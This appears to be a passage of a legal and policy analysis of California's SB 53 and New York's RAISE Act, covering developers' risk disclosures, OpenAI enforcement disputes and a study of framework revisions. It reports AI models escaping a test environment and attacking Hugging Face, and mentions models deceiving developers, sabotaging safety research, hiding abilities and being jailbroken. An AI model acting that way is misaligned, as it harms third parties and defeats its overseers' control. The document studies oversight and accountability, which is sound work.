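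The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had then failed to follow the framework by not putting required safeguards in place before release. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

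OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this interpretation in the safety report released with the model. Based on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

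Critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same view. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks without human help.

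The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI reported that the model kept making coherent progress through multi-step cyber operations, which suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but that it failed the hardest scenarios. Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Improved autonomy doesn't show that the model had reached the level OpenAI had in mind, but OpenAI had not published a level that anyone could check against.

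The ambiguity in OpenAI's framework weakens enforcement. To win a penalty, the Attorney General would have to show that the framework required the safeguards and that any condition on them was met. OpenAI wrote the framework, explained the disputed words in the document that announced the model, chose the tests and employed the experts who interpreted the results. A court might interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. But it might also hesitate to penalize a company for breaking a rule that a reasonable person could read either way.

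The same thing could happen with an assumption about safeguards. Imagine that the framework for Model M contained this promise:

> We will test a version without refusals when a model shows high biological capability and is widely available.

A developer could sell Model M to a million subscribers, decide that "widely available" meant published weights, and skip the test. Officials would then be arguing about what that phrase means instead of the missing result. If the developer had promised to run the test on every model it releases, they would have much less to argue about.

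The good-faith exemption wouldn't necessarily protect the developer in that case, because it covers statements, not compliance with the framework. A company that honestly misread its own promise could still owe a penalty for breaking it, though perhaps a small one. But the exemption would cover the company's public statement that it had complied, if its reading of the promise was reasonable.

OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute by rewriting the framework and publishing its reasons, as the Act allows. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, made this point when he called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

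In September 2026, the Midas Project made another allegation, based on a more definite promise. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, in which it promised to assess each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each. The system cards for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements.

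This allegation looks harder for OpenAI to answer. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken the promise. If it assigned them internally, they are results of assessments under its framework, so the system cards should have summarised them. OpenAI's best reply is probably that its evaluations under the Preparedness Framework served the same purpose, but the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

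### What the Attorney General has done

When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That month, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). He has announced no case over the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation.

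Attorney General Bonta has acted over a different event, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November, he sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

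The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a community. It doesn't cite SB 53, which makes sense because the July attack fits that law badly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the Act didn't cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the Act, considers this a mistake. Under the Act, a loss of control is a critical safety incident if it causes death, bodily injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, such as more than $1 billion in property damage. It also counts if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that materially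 increases catastrophic risk.

The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for a penalty, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can also seek up to $2,500 per violation, which can add up to more than SB 53's penalty. In a 2022 case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, calculated by counting misleading communications individually.

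A central allegation in Bonta's complaint is that OpenAI puts safeguards on its released models but deliberately removes or omits them in experiments and training. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it ran those experiments under strict control and constant oversight. If a court agrees, its reasoning could help a future case about a claim that is true only when safeguards are on. OpenAI disputes the suit. Its spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the state was singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

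The complaint also suggests that officials may have trouble finding out what a developer assumed. SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's power to request information, so Bonta relied on subpoenas. He alleges that OpenAI answered with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. After the September subpoena, OpenAI had said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

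### The free-speech objection

A developer facing a penalty could also argue that the state can't force it to publish opinions about its own products. The First Amendment limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it, and California has recently lost several cases of this kind.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked parts of a law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court concluded that the law probably compelled companies to reveal opinions on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and mitigate the risk of exposing children to harmful content. That case is more worrying for SB 53 because it concerned a written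 risk assessment. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise makes it form and publish an opinion on how dangerous a model's answers are, a question that divides experts.

The state's main answer is that some compelled disclosures face a much easier test. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a US Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and isn't unduly burdensome. The Ninth Circuit applied this test in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), when it let a city require phone shops to tell customers about exposure to radio waves. SB 53 also leaves the developer to choose its own thresholds and methods, then asks it to summarise what it did. And helping someone build a weapon is a long way from the lawful opinions at issue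 in *X Corp.*

The easier *Zauderer* test may not cover the whole report, because a statement such as "Model M poses a low catastrophic risk" is a judgement, unlike "We tested Model M on 40 students with its filters on", which is a fact. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law that required pregnancy centres to post notices about state services that included abortion. If the stricter test applied to the risk summaries, the state could point to its interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would have to show that less restrictive measures wouldn't work.

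This makes a duty to state the three assumptions easier to defend than much of what SB 53 already requires. The assumptions are facts the developer knows: who took part in a test, what access they had and whether the filters were on. A duty to predict which attackers are most likely would be harder to defend.

The ban on misleading statements is easier to defend under the First Amendment, which doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. A developer could respond that a system card is closer to a scientific paper than to an advertisement, and that punishing every missing assumption would turn the ban into a disclosure duty the legislature never enacted. That gives a court another reason to punish an omission only when it creates a half-truth.

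## What does New York's RAISE Act change?

New York's amended RAISE Act adds very little to what California already requires developers to disclose about their assumptions. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. Those records would usually have shown what access the testers had and whether the safeguards were on. The amended Act does create an office that can write rules for frontier developers, which California lacks. That office could probably require developers to state all three assumptions, but it apparently hadn't proposed to do so by late November 2026.

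### The version passed in June 2025

The June text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. Before deploying a model, a company had to publish a "safety and security protocol" and start keeping records of its tests.

The records had to cover the specific tests and results behind any assessment that the law or the company's own protocol required, with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The company had to keep the records until five years after it stopped deploying the model.

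Suppose Model M's developer ran two tests of biological risk: a set of 300 virology questions, and a trial in which 40 students planned a laboratory procedure with the model's help. To repeat the question set, an outsider would need to know whether the model's refusals were active, which tools it had and how many attempts it made at each question. The record would therefore have revealed whether safeguards were active and many of the access conditions. To repeat the trial, the outsider would also need to know how much training the students had and how long they worked.

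But the record of the question set might contain nothing about the assumed attacker. The record of the trial would show only whom the developer tested, and the developer could still publish a claim about "anyone".

Developers had to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible", and no clause required them to publish it or send it to officials. One clause let the Attorney General ask for the protocol with almost no redactions, but it didn't mention test records, so officials would probably have needed a subpoena to see them.

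The public would have learned more from the protocol. It had to describe in detail how the developer would test whether a model could be misused, modified, run with more computing power or combined with other software in ways that increased the risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. These tests mostly concern access conditions, though modification is also relevant to safeguards. The protocol also had to describe cybersecurity protections against unauthorised access and misuse, "including by sophisticated actors". That phrase is much vaguer than the EU Code's ten professionals with EUR 1 million, but a developer could hardly have met the requirement by planning only for novices.

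The June text also prohibited developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the required documents. This ban would have settled much of the argument about half-truths that California's law leaves open, although the Attorney General would have had to prove that the developer knew the statement or omission was false or misleading. It might not have covered a misleading sentence in a system card, because system cards weren't among the required documents.

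### How California's text replaced it

Governor Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she approved it on the condition that the legislature pass amendments they had already agreed on. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

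The June text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, or about 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, so the original was apparently in force for about a week.

The amendment replaced the whole article with one based on California's law, though MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that lawmakers preserved several important provisions. It removed the requirements for replicable test records and a detailed testing procedure, the ban on misleading omissions, and the ban on deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul may well have been right that "unreasonable risk" gave developers too little guidance, but the testing clauses were among the most specific in the bill, and the amendment replaced them with a duty to publish four short summaries.

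The amendments did give the public more information about individual models. The June text didn't require developers to publish any results for them. Under the amended text, bill S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), a large developer must publish the same four summaries that California requires with each new frontier model. Readers will learn what Model M's developer concluded, but perhaps not the assumptions behind that conclusion.

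| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Indirect, where tests had human participants | Weak indirect duty at most |
| Access conditions | Express in the testing procedure, indirect for individual tests | Express for intended uses and general restrictions, none for an attacker's access |
| Safeguard status | Indirect, through test records | Weak indirect duty at most |
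| Where the information goes | Public protocol, private test records | Public transparency report |

New York's wording is more helpful than California's because it requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each one. A developer that wrote only that it sets thresholds in consultation with experts might satisfy California's law, but that would hardly count as a detailed description in New York. A detailed threshold will often mention an attacker, as OpenAI's wording about novices did, and the developer must then comply with that threshold. Few companies will want separate frameworks for the two states, so New York's wording may also make the frameworks that Californians read more informative. The requirement for detail doesn't apply to transparency reports,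 for which both states require only "summaries".

Developers in New York could also point out in court that the legislature enacted a ban on misleading omissions and then repealed it. However, lawmakers replaced the entire article to match another state's law and may never have considered the wording on omissions by itself, which weakens the argument. The amended ban on misleading statements is the same as California's, so it should cover half-truths in New York if it does in California.

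New York's Act has no whistleblower section, so employees would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law. That law also protects individual contractors, which could help the outside testers whom California's Act leaves unprotected.

### What the new office does

The new office in the Department of Financial Services is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. It registers large developers, receives their confidential reports and can make rules.

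A large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts, but it doesn't have to include any information about the company's models or their risks.

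The contacts receive the office's inquiries, so an official who found Model M's report unclear would know whom to ask. However, the Act sets no deadline for answering and no penalty for an incomplete answer, while the European Commission's requests for information have both.

Large developers also pay for the office, in proportionate shares. As a hypothetical example, if the office cost $12 million a year to run and six developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, twice the maximum penalty for a first violation. This arrangement could let the office hire specialists without competing for money in the state budget.

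Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. It need not explain how an attacker reached the model or which safeguards failed.

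The amended definition of an incident also leaves out many events that would show an assumption to be wrong. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the June text, a theft, a critical failure of technical controls or a model acting without a user's request could each count if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so OpenAI might have had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face. The amended definition probably wouldn't cover the attack, for much the same reasons as California's definition.

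The office has more control than its Californian counterpart over the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. Developers need its agreement to submit them on any schedule other than a quarterly one. The office can pass summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share such reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. If Model M's developer told New York that it had assumed no employee would misuse the model, officials elsewhere might then be able to question that assumption too.

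### Could the office make developers state their assumptions?

Section 1429 authorises the office to make rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they will facilitate safety and transparency "consistent with the underlying purpose of this article". The section's examples are providing information after an incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office.

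Suppose the office proposed this rule:

> For each assessment it summarises, a large frontier developer shall state what skill and resources it assumed an attacker would have, how the attacker would reach the model, and which safeguards were active.

The first sentence of section 1429 may be enough to support a rule about what a summary must contain. The Act requires "summaries" without defining them, and such a rule is a natural way to implement that duty. The section's second sentence also helps, because it mentions publication and introduces its examples with "including but not limited to". The legislature's findings call for "standardized" disclosures, which developers can't produce if each decides for itself what to leave out.

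A developer's best argument against this reading is that the examples concern incidents and sharing documents, so the power shouldn't extend to the contents of a report that the legislature had already specified item by item. A developer could also object that "may consider" doesn't mean "may adopt", but that argument is weaker because no office needs a law's permission to consider a rule.

It could also cite *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking. One reason was that the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on restrictions, so the council was making a policy choice that belonged to legislators. With the RAISE Act, the legislature went further, passing a duty to keep replicable test records and then repealing it. A rule that restored that duty would be very hard to defend. The proposed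 rule is much easier to defend, because a developer could comply with a sentence or two that wouldn't let anyone rerun the test.

So the office could probably adopt the proposed rule, although no court has interpreted section 1429. The power covers reporting and publishing information, so the office could not use it to require new tests. Model M's developer could comply by writing that it had considered only novices using the public chat product. That would be a poor assessment, but readers would know its limits.

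A rule requiring developers to describe the attacker they assume would also close the gap in the redaction clauses. Developers would have to publish the description or redact it, normally with a reason, instead of leaving it out.

The office also has less formal options. It must set up a way for developers to submit their internal-use summaries, and it could design a form with a box for each assumption. A developer that left a box blank could argue that the Act requires only a summary, but the office would still see that the assumption was missing. From 2028, the office must also publish an annual report that can recommend changes to the Act, so it could ask the legislature to expressly require developers to state their assumptions.

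### Who can punish a developer

| Failure | Who acts | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Not filing a disclosure statement, or not correcting false information in one | The office, after notice and a hearing | $1,000 a day |
| Not paying the office's fees | The office, after notice and a hearing | The amount owed |
| Publishing or sending a document that doesn't comply, making a prohibited misleading statement, not reporting an incident, or breaking its own framework | The Attorney General, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

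The office can therefore write a rule about transparency reports but can't fine anyone for breaking it. The Attorney General would have to sue, presumably arguing that the report was not a "compliant document". As in California, these penalties apply only to large developers.

The June text allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and let the Attorney General seek a court order as well as money. The amended section lists only monetary penalties. New York's penalties are still slightly tougher than California's for repeat offenders. A developer that published three unlawful reports could owe up to $7 million in New York and $3 million in California, if each report counted as a separate violation.

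The Act expressly creates no private right to sue, but it leaves other laws in place. Under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, the Attorney General can investigate repeated fraud or illegal acts in business, issue subpoenas and ask a court for an injunction. This older power may be the best way to learn which assumptions a developer left out of its report.

### On the eve of January 2027

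New York has set up most of its registration system. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment on 21 September. The registration portal opened in November. According to The Paypers, a state spokesperson wouldn't explain how New York would act against companies that failed to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

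There has been much less progress on what developers must write. A late-November compliance guide in the National Law Review describes Department of Financial Services guidance on when to file internal-use summaries (within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter), but mentions no draft rules. New York normally gives the public at least 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, so a new rule on transparency reports could hardly be in force by 1 January unless the office used an emergency procedure. Hochul has been considering ways to extend the law, but Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) describes only a "kill switch" for shutting down an out-of-control model.

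On 10 November, Hochul also launched a state research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced models independently. It will work with the office to review developers' frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* noted that the centre may be limited because it can study only what companies disclose publicly. The centre's scientists are the kind of third party who could have used the replicable test records in the June text, had the state obtained them. If Model M's report leaves out the version tested or the tools used, the scientists can run their own tests, but they won't know whether a different result contradicts the developer's claim or only reflects different assumptions.

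## What have developers disclosed since the duties began?

Anthropic and OpenAI often specify the attacker they have in mind or state whether safeguards were on in their headline risk claims, but they seldom explain how the attacker would reach the model. Much of this wording dates from voluntary practice before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers also keep revising the frameworks that SB 53 makes binding. A study of revisions since 2024 found that companies clearly identify only about a third of the important changes in their own accounts of the revisions.

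### Compliance frameworks and voluntary policies

Anthropic published its framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the Act took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023, under which models with more dangerous abilities get stronger safeguards. It said in its announcement that the new Frontier Compliance Framework would cover SB 53 and other rules, while the older policy would remain voluntary and could differ from what the law requires.

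In May 2026, OpenAI made a similar distinction between legal requirements and additional practices. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under SB 53, and OpenAI (2026) announced that the older Preparedness Framework would still cover practices that go beyond the law.

The division between voluntary policies and compliance frameworks affects which promises the state can enforce, because SB 53 doesn't bind a developer to its voluntary policies. Suppose Model M's developer promised in a voluntary policy to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, but left that promise out of its compliance framework. The developer could skip the test and argue that it had broken no law.

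Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 presents the company's catastrophic-risk results as evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy, although SB 53 requires a summary of assessments under the compliance framework. The same tests presumably serve both the policy and the framework, but readers have to work out which results correspond to a binding promise.

OpenAI's framework fixes some assumptions in advance. A model reaches the middle risk tier for chemical and biological weapons when it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", so a biology student would probably count. The definition gives no budget or timescale. OpenAI compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. That baseline predates today's chatbots, so OpenAI can't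 discount a model's help on the grounds that a rival's model already offers it.

The top tier covers experts developing a highly dangerous new threat, and models that can complete the whole process without a person when connected to the right equipment. The cyber tiers are less precise about who the model would be helping. The middle one covers help for "small organizations", and the top one mostly covers what the model can do by itself. None of the tiers specifies whether testers should measure the model with its safeguards on.

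The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI's recent system cards contained no risk tiers. OpenAI has some room to argue that it didn't have to assign tiers every time, because it promised to use them to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". But it also promised, without that qualification, to "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting any remaining risk, which weakens that argument.

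### Assumptions in the risk claims

The table shows which of the three assumptions appear in eight claims or thresholds. Four are Anthropic's, from its system cards for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Three are OpenAI's. Two of these come from its framework, and the third is its explanation of the "Critical" cybersecurity rating it gave GPT-6 Astra, which appears in Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The last is Meta's, from its April 2026 framework, as quoted in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of framework revisions.

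These are a few selected cases, so they can't show how common any practice is. "Not named" means only that the claim itself doesn't state the assumption. A long system card may state it in a later chapter.

| Claim or threshold | Assumed attacker | Access conditions | Safeguard status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5, biological | "threat actors who otherwise lack the ability", and those "with existing expertise" | Not named | Not named |
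| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, biological | "well-resourced threat actors" | Not named | "unsafeguarded" |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, biological | Not named | Not named | Named for release ("the same ASL-3 protections"), not for testing |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8, cyber | Not named | Not named | "operating without safeguards" |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, tier 2, biological | "novice actors" | Not named | Not named |
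| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, tier 3, cyber | Not named; the model acts "without human intervention" | "tool-augmented" | Not named |
| Campus Technology on GPT-6 Astra, cyber | Not named | "given the appropriate tools and access" | Not named |
| Zhu on Meta's framework, high-risk threshold | Not named | Not named | "pre-mitigation testing" and "fully mitigated model" |

In its claim about Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic briefly distinguished between two groups of potential attackers, a difference that a claim about "anyone" would have hidden. It considered the model's help "limited" for people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise. Readers can't tell from the claim alone whether the help would still be "limited" for someone who got past the safeguards.

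The Claude Mythos 5 claim is more alarming, partly because it is about the model without safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model stayed below its threshold for novel weapons, though this was much less clear than for earlier models. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. The claim leaves out how such a group would get a copy without safeguards, and stopping a state from stealing the weights requires different defences from stopping a user from defeating the filters.

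For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave a category instead. It treated the model as having "CB-1" abilities, which concern existing weapons, but not "CB-2" abilities, which concern new ones. Readers have to consult Anthropic's policy to learn whose abilities these labels describe.

The Claude Opus 4.8 card is a good example of a developer stating the conditions its findings apply to. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from releasing the model were low "given our current mitigations", and a few lines later reported cyber results for the model without safeguards.

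OpenAI's "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra is a claim about what the model can do. According to Campus Technology, the rating means that the model can find unknown security flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person directing each step, if it has the "appropriate" tools and access. The description does not specify which tools or what access.

The rating doesn't describe what an ordinary customer gets, either. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI had limited the public model to defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, and planned to give trusted users access to more. OpenAI said its protections against cyber abuse included refusals, filters, and detection after the fact. It wrote that Astra was "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers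 can't tell from that comparison how much effort jailbreaking Astra would take.

In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's system card for an earlier model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones. His impression fits the table, where Anthropic names safeguard status more often than OpenAI does, but it is one commentator's view, and a longer card doesn't necessarily state more assumptions.

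### Safeguards that cover only some users

A statement that a model has safeguards can be true for most users and false for others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic explains this at the start of the card, so readers know that a claim about one form may not hold for the other.

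Anthropic also runs a trusted-access programme through which cybersecurity professionals can apply for access that its safeguards would normally restrict. It gave more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

Sometimes the exception becomes public only later. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic released its first models with biological-weapons filters in May 2025, but the filters didn't run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. During those eleven months, a statement that the models had their filters on would have been wrong for the contractors' chats. This doesn't mean any contractor asked for help with a weapon.

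Anthropic disclosed this gap itself on 14 August in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 probably would not have made the gap public. The Act doesn't clearly require a new transparency report when a developer finds that a safeguard missed some users. If contractor chats count as internal use, the gap might belong in the confidential summaries for Cal OES.

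Developers have also volunteered some information about how they use models internally. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used a Mythos model late in the model's development, and OpenAI's statement that researchers used its Codex model to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. For Astra, OpenAI also described its internal safeguards, including stricter isolation, monitoring of complete sessions, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

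### Public summaries for the EU

OpenAI also presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the confidential Safety and Security Framework that the Code's signatories give the EU's AI Office. The public summary contains no results for any particular model because it doesn't summarize a Model Report. Measure 10.2 covers those summaries separately.

The summary also doesn't describe the thief, the only attacker whom signatories must expressly describe. The public document lists encryption, access controls, staff screening and security testing, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI designed them to stop ten professionals with EUR 1 million or to stop a state intelligence service.

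OpenAI may have good reasons for that omission, but SB 53 didn't require it to give them, because the *Frontier Governance Framework* has no marked redactions. The section on publication and redactions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the company's approach for Risk Reports.

OpenAI's framework says that the company documents its results in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it says SB 53 calls a transparency report. This is confusing because the EU report is confidential and the Californian one is public, so if they were the same document, OpenAI would have to publish its Model Reports. OpenAI says it also publishes details in system cards, so the system card is probably the public report for California, and the AI Office probably receives a fuller document.

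A company could also treat a system card as its summary of the Model Report, since Measure 10.2 calls only for high-level descriptions. Such a summary might omit estimates that the confidential report must include. For example, the headline claim for Claude Opus 4.8 gives the overall risk with mitigations in place, but not the risk with the model's full abilities brought out.

### How developers revise their frameworks

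Zhu's September 2026 study is the most detailed evidence on whether outsiders can follow changes to these promises. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and compared 12 pairs of successive versions from seven companies. Earlier assessments, such as one that scored 12 developers against 65 criteria, mostly judged frameworks at one point in time.

The comparison covered 710 commitments, meaning statements in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly. Zhu recorded whether each had changed in a way that matters, for example in its scope, threshold or strength of wording. Zhu then read the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and checked whether a reader could learn from that account alone that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

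Eight of the pairs came with such an account. These pairs contained 392 material changes, and the accounts failed to clearly identify 252 of them (64%). For 134 of the 252, the company mentioned the general subject, for instance that procedural commitments had changed, but not what had happened to the particular promise. The accounts did not mention the other 118.

Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Almost all of that difference comes from changes they mentioned only in general terms. The share they didn't mention at all was about the same, at 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings.

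The companies differed a good deal:

- Anthropic made 86 material changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Its account ran to more than 14,000 words and clearly identified 28 of them. It didn't mention dropping a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.
- Google DeepMind gave the most complete account of the eight for its April 2026 revision, which strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. The account clearly identified eight of the strengthenings and none of the weakenings.
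- Meta stated plainly in April 2026 that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

Changes to testing methods were among the hardest to follow, and 72% of them were not clearly identified. A change to a promise to test a model with its safeguards removed would fall into this category.

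A model from Anthropic's Claude family did the study's first round of coding, which covered Anthropic's own documents among others, and only Zhu checked the codes by hand. Two other Claude models later coded a small sample. Their codes matched Zhu's 94% of the time on whether an account mentioned a change, but much less often on whether the mention was clear enough. After re-examining disputed cases, Zhu cut the estimate of changes missing altogether from 53% to 30%. The 64% figure had started at 67%, so it is the more robust result, although it depends on Zhu's strict standard for a clear account.

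### What the 30-day rule catches

SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish and justify a "material modification" to its framework. As Zhu points out, a justification explains why a framework changed but doesn't have to list what changed. The Act also doesn't define a material modification or require developers to keep old versions online.

Suppose Model M's developer replaced "we will test a version without refusals" with "we will test appropriate versions", and published this justification:

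> We have updated our biological testing commitments to reflect better methods and to keep them practical as models improve.

That would probably comply. A reader could find out what the developer had dropped only by comparing the two texts. The EU Code goes a little further. Signatories must send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, so the Office can make the comparison itself.

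Anthropic and OpenAI both commit in their compliance frameworks to publish a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of a material update. SB 53 does not require the changelog, and its entries can be brief.

In its entry for 8 June 2026, Anthropic said it had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". That same month, it published the system card in which it judged, with less confidence than before, that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for novel weapons. The card may have applied the voluntary policy's threshold, which may differ from the framework's. Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions of its compliance framework from the site that hosts it, so an outsider without a saved copy can't check whether the June revision raised or lowered the threshold.

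xAI's revision of its framework fits the rule least well. The company dated one version 30 December 2025, two days before the Act took effect, and the next 30 June 2026. Zhu counted 44 material changes between them, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The earlier version allowed release only if a model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, and the later one replaced that threshold with general criteria for acceptable risk. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation.

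If this is xAI's framework for SB 53 and the changes amounted to a material modification, xAI had to publish a justification by 30 July. It might have published one that Zhu missed. It could also argue that the Act's test applies to the framework as a whole, while Zhu counted changes to individual commitments. But removing a numerical condition for release looks material on almost any reading.

No official has a duty to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the Act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Outsiders can notice a missing justification more easily than a test that a developer quietly skipped.

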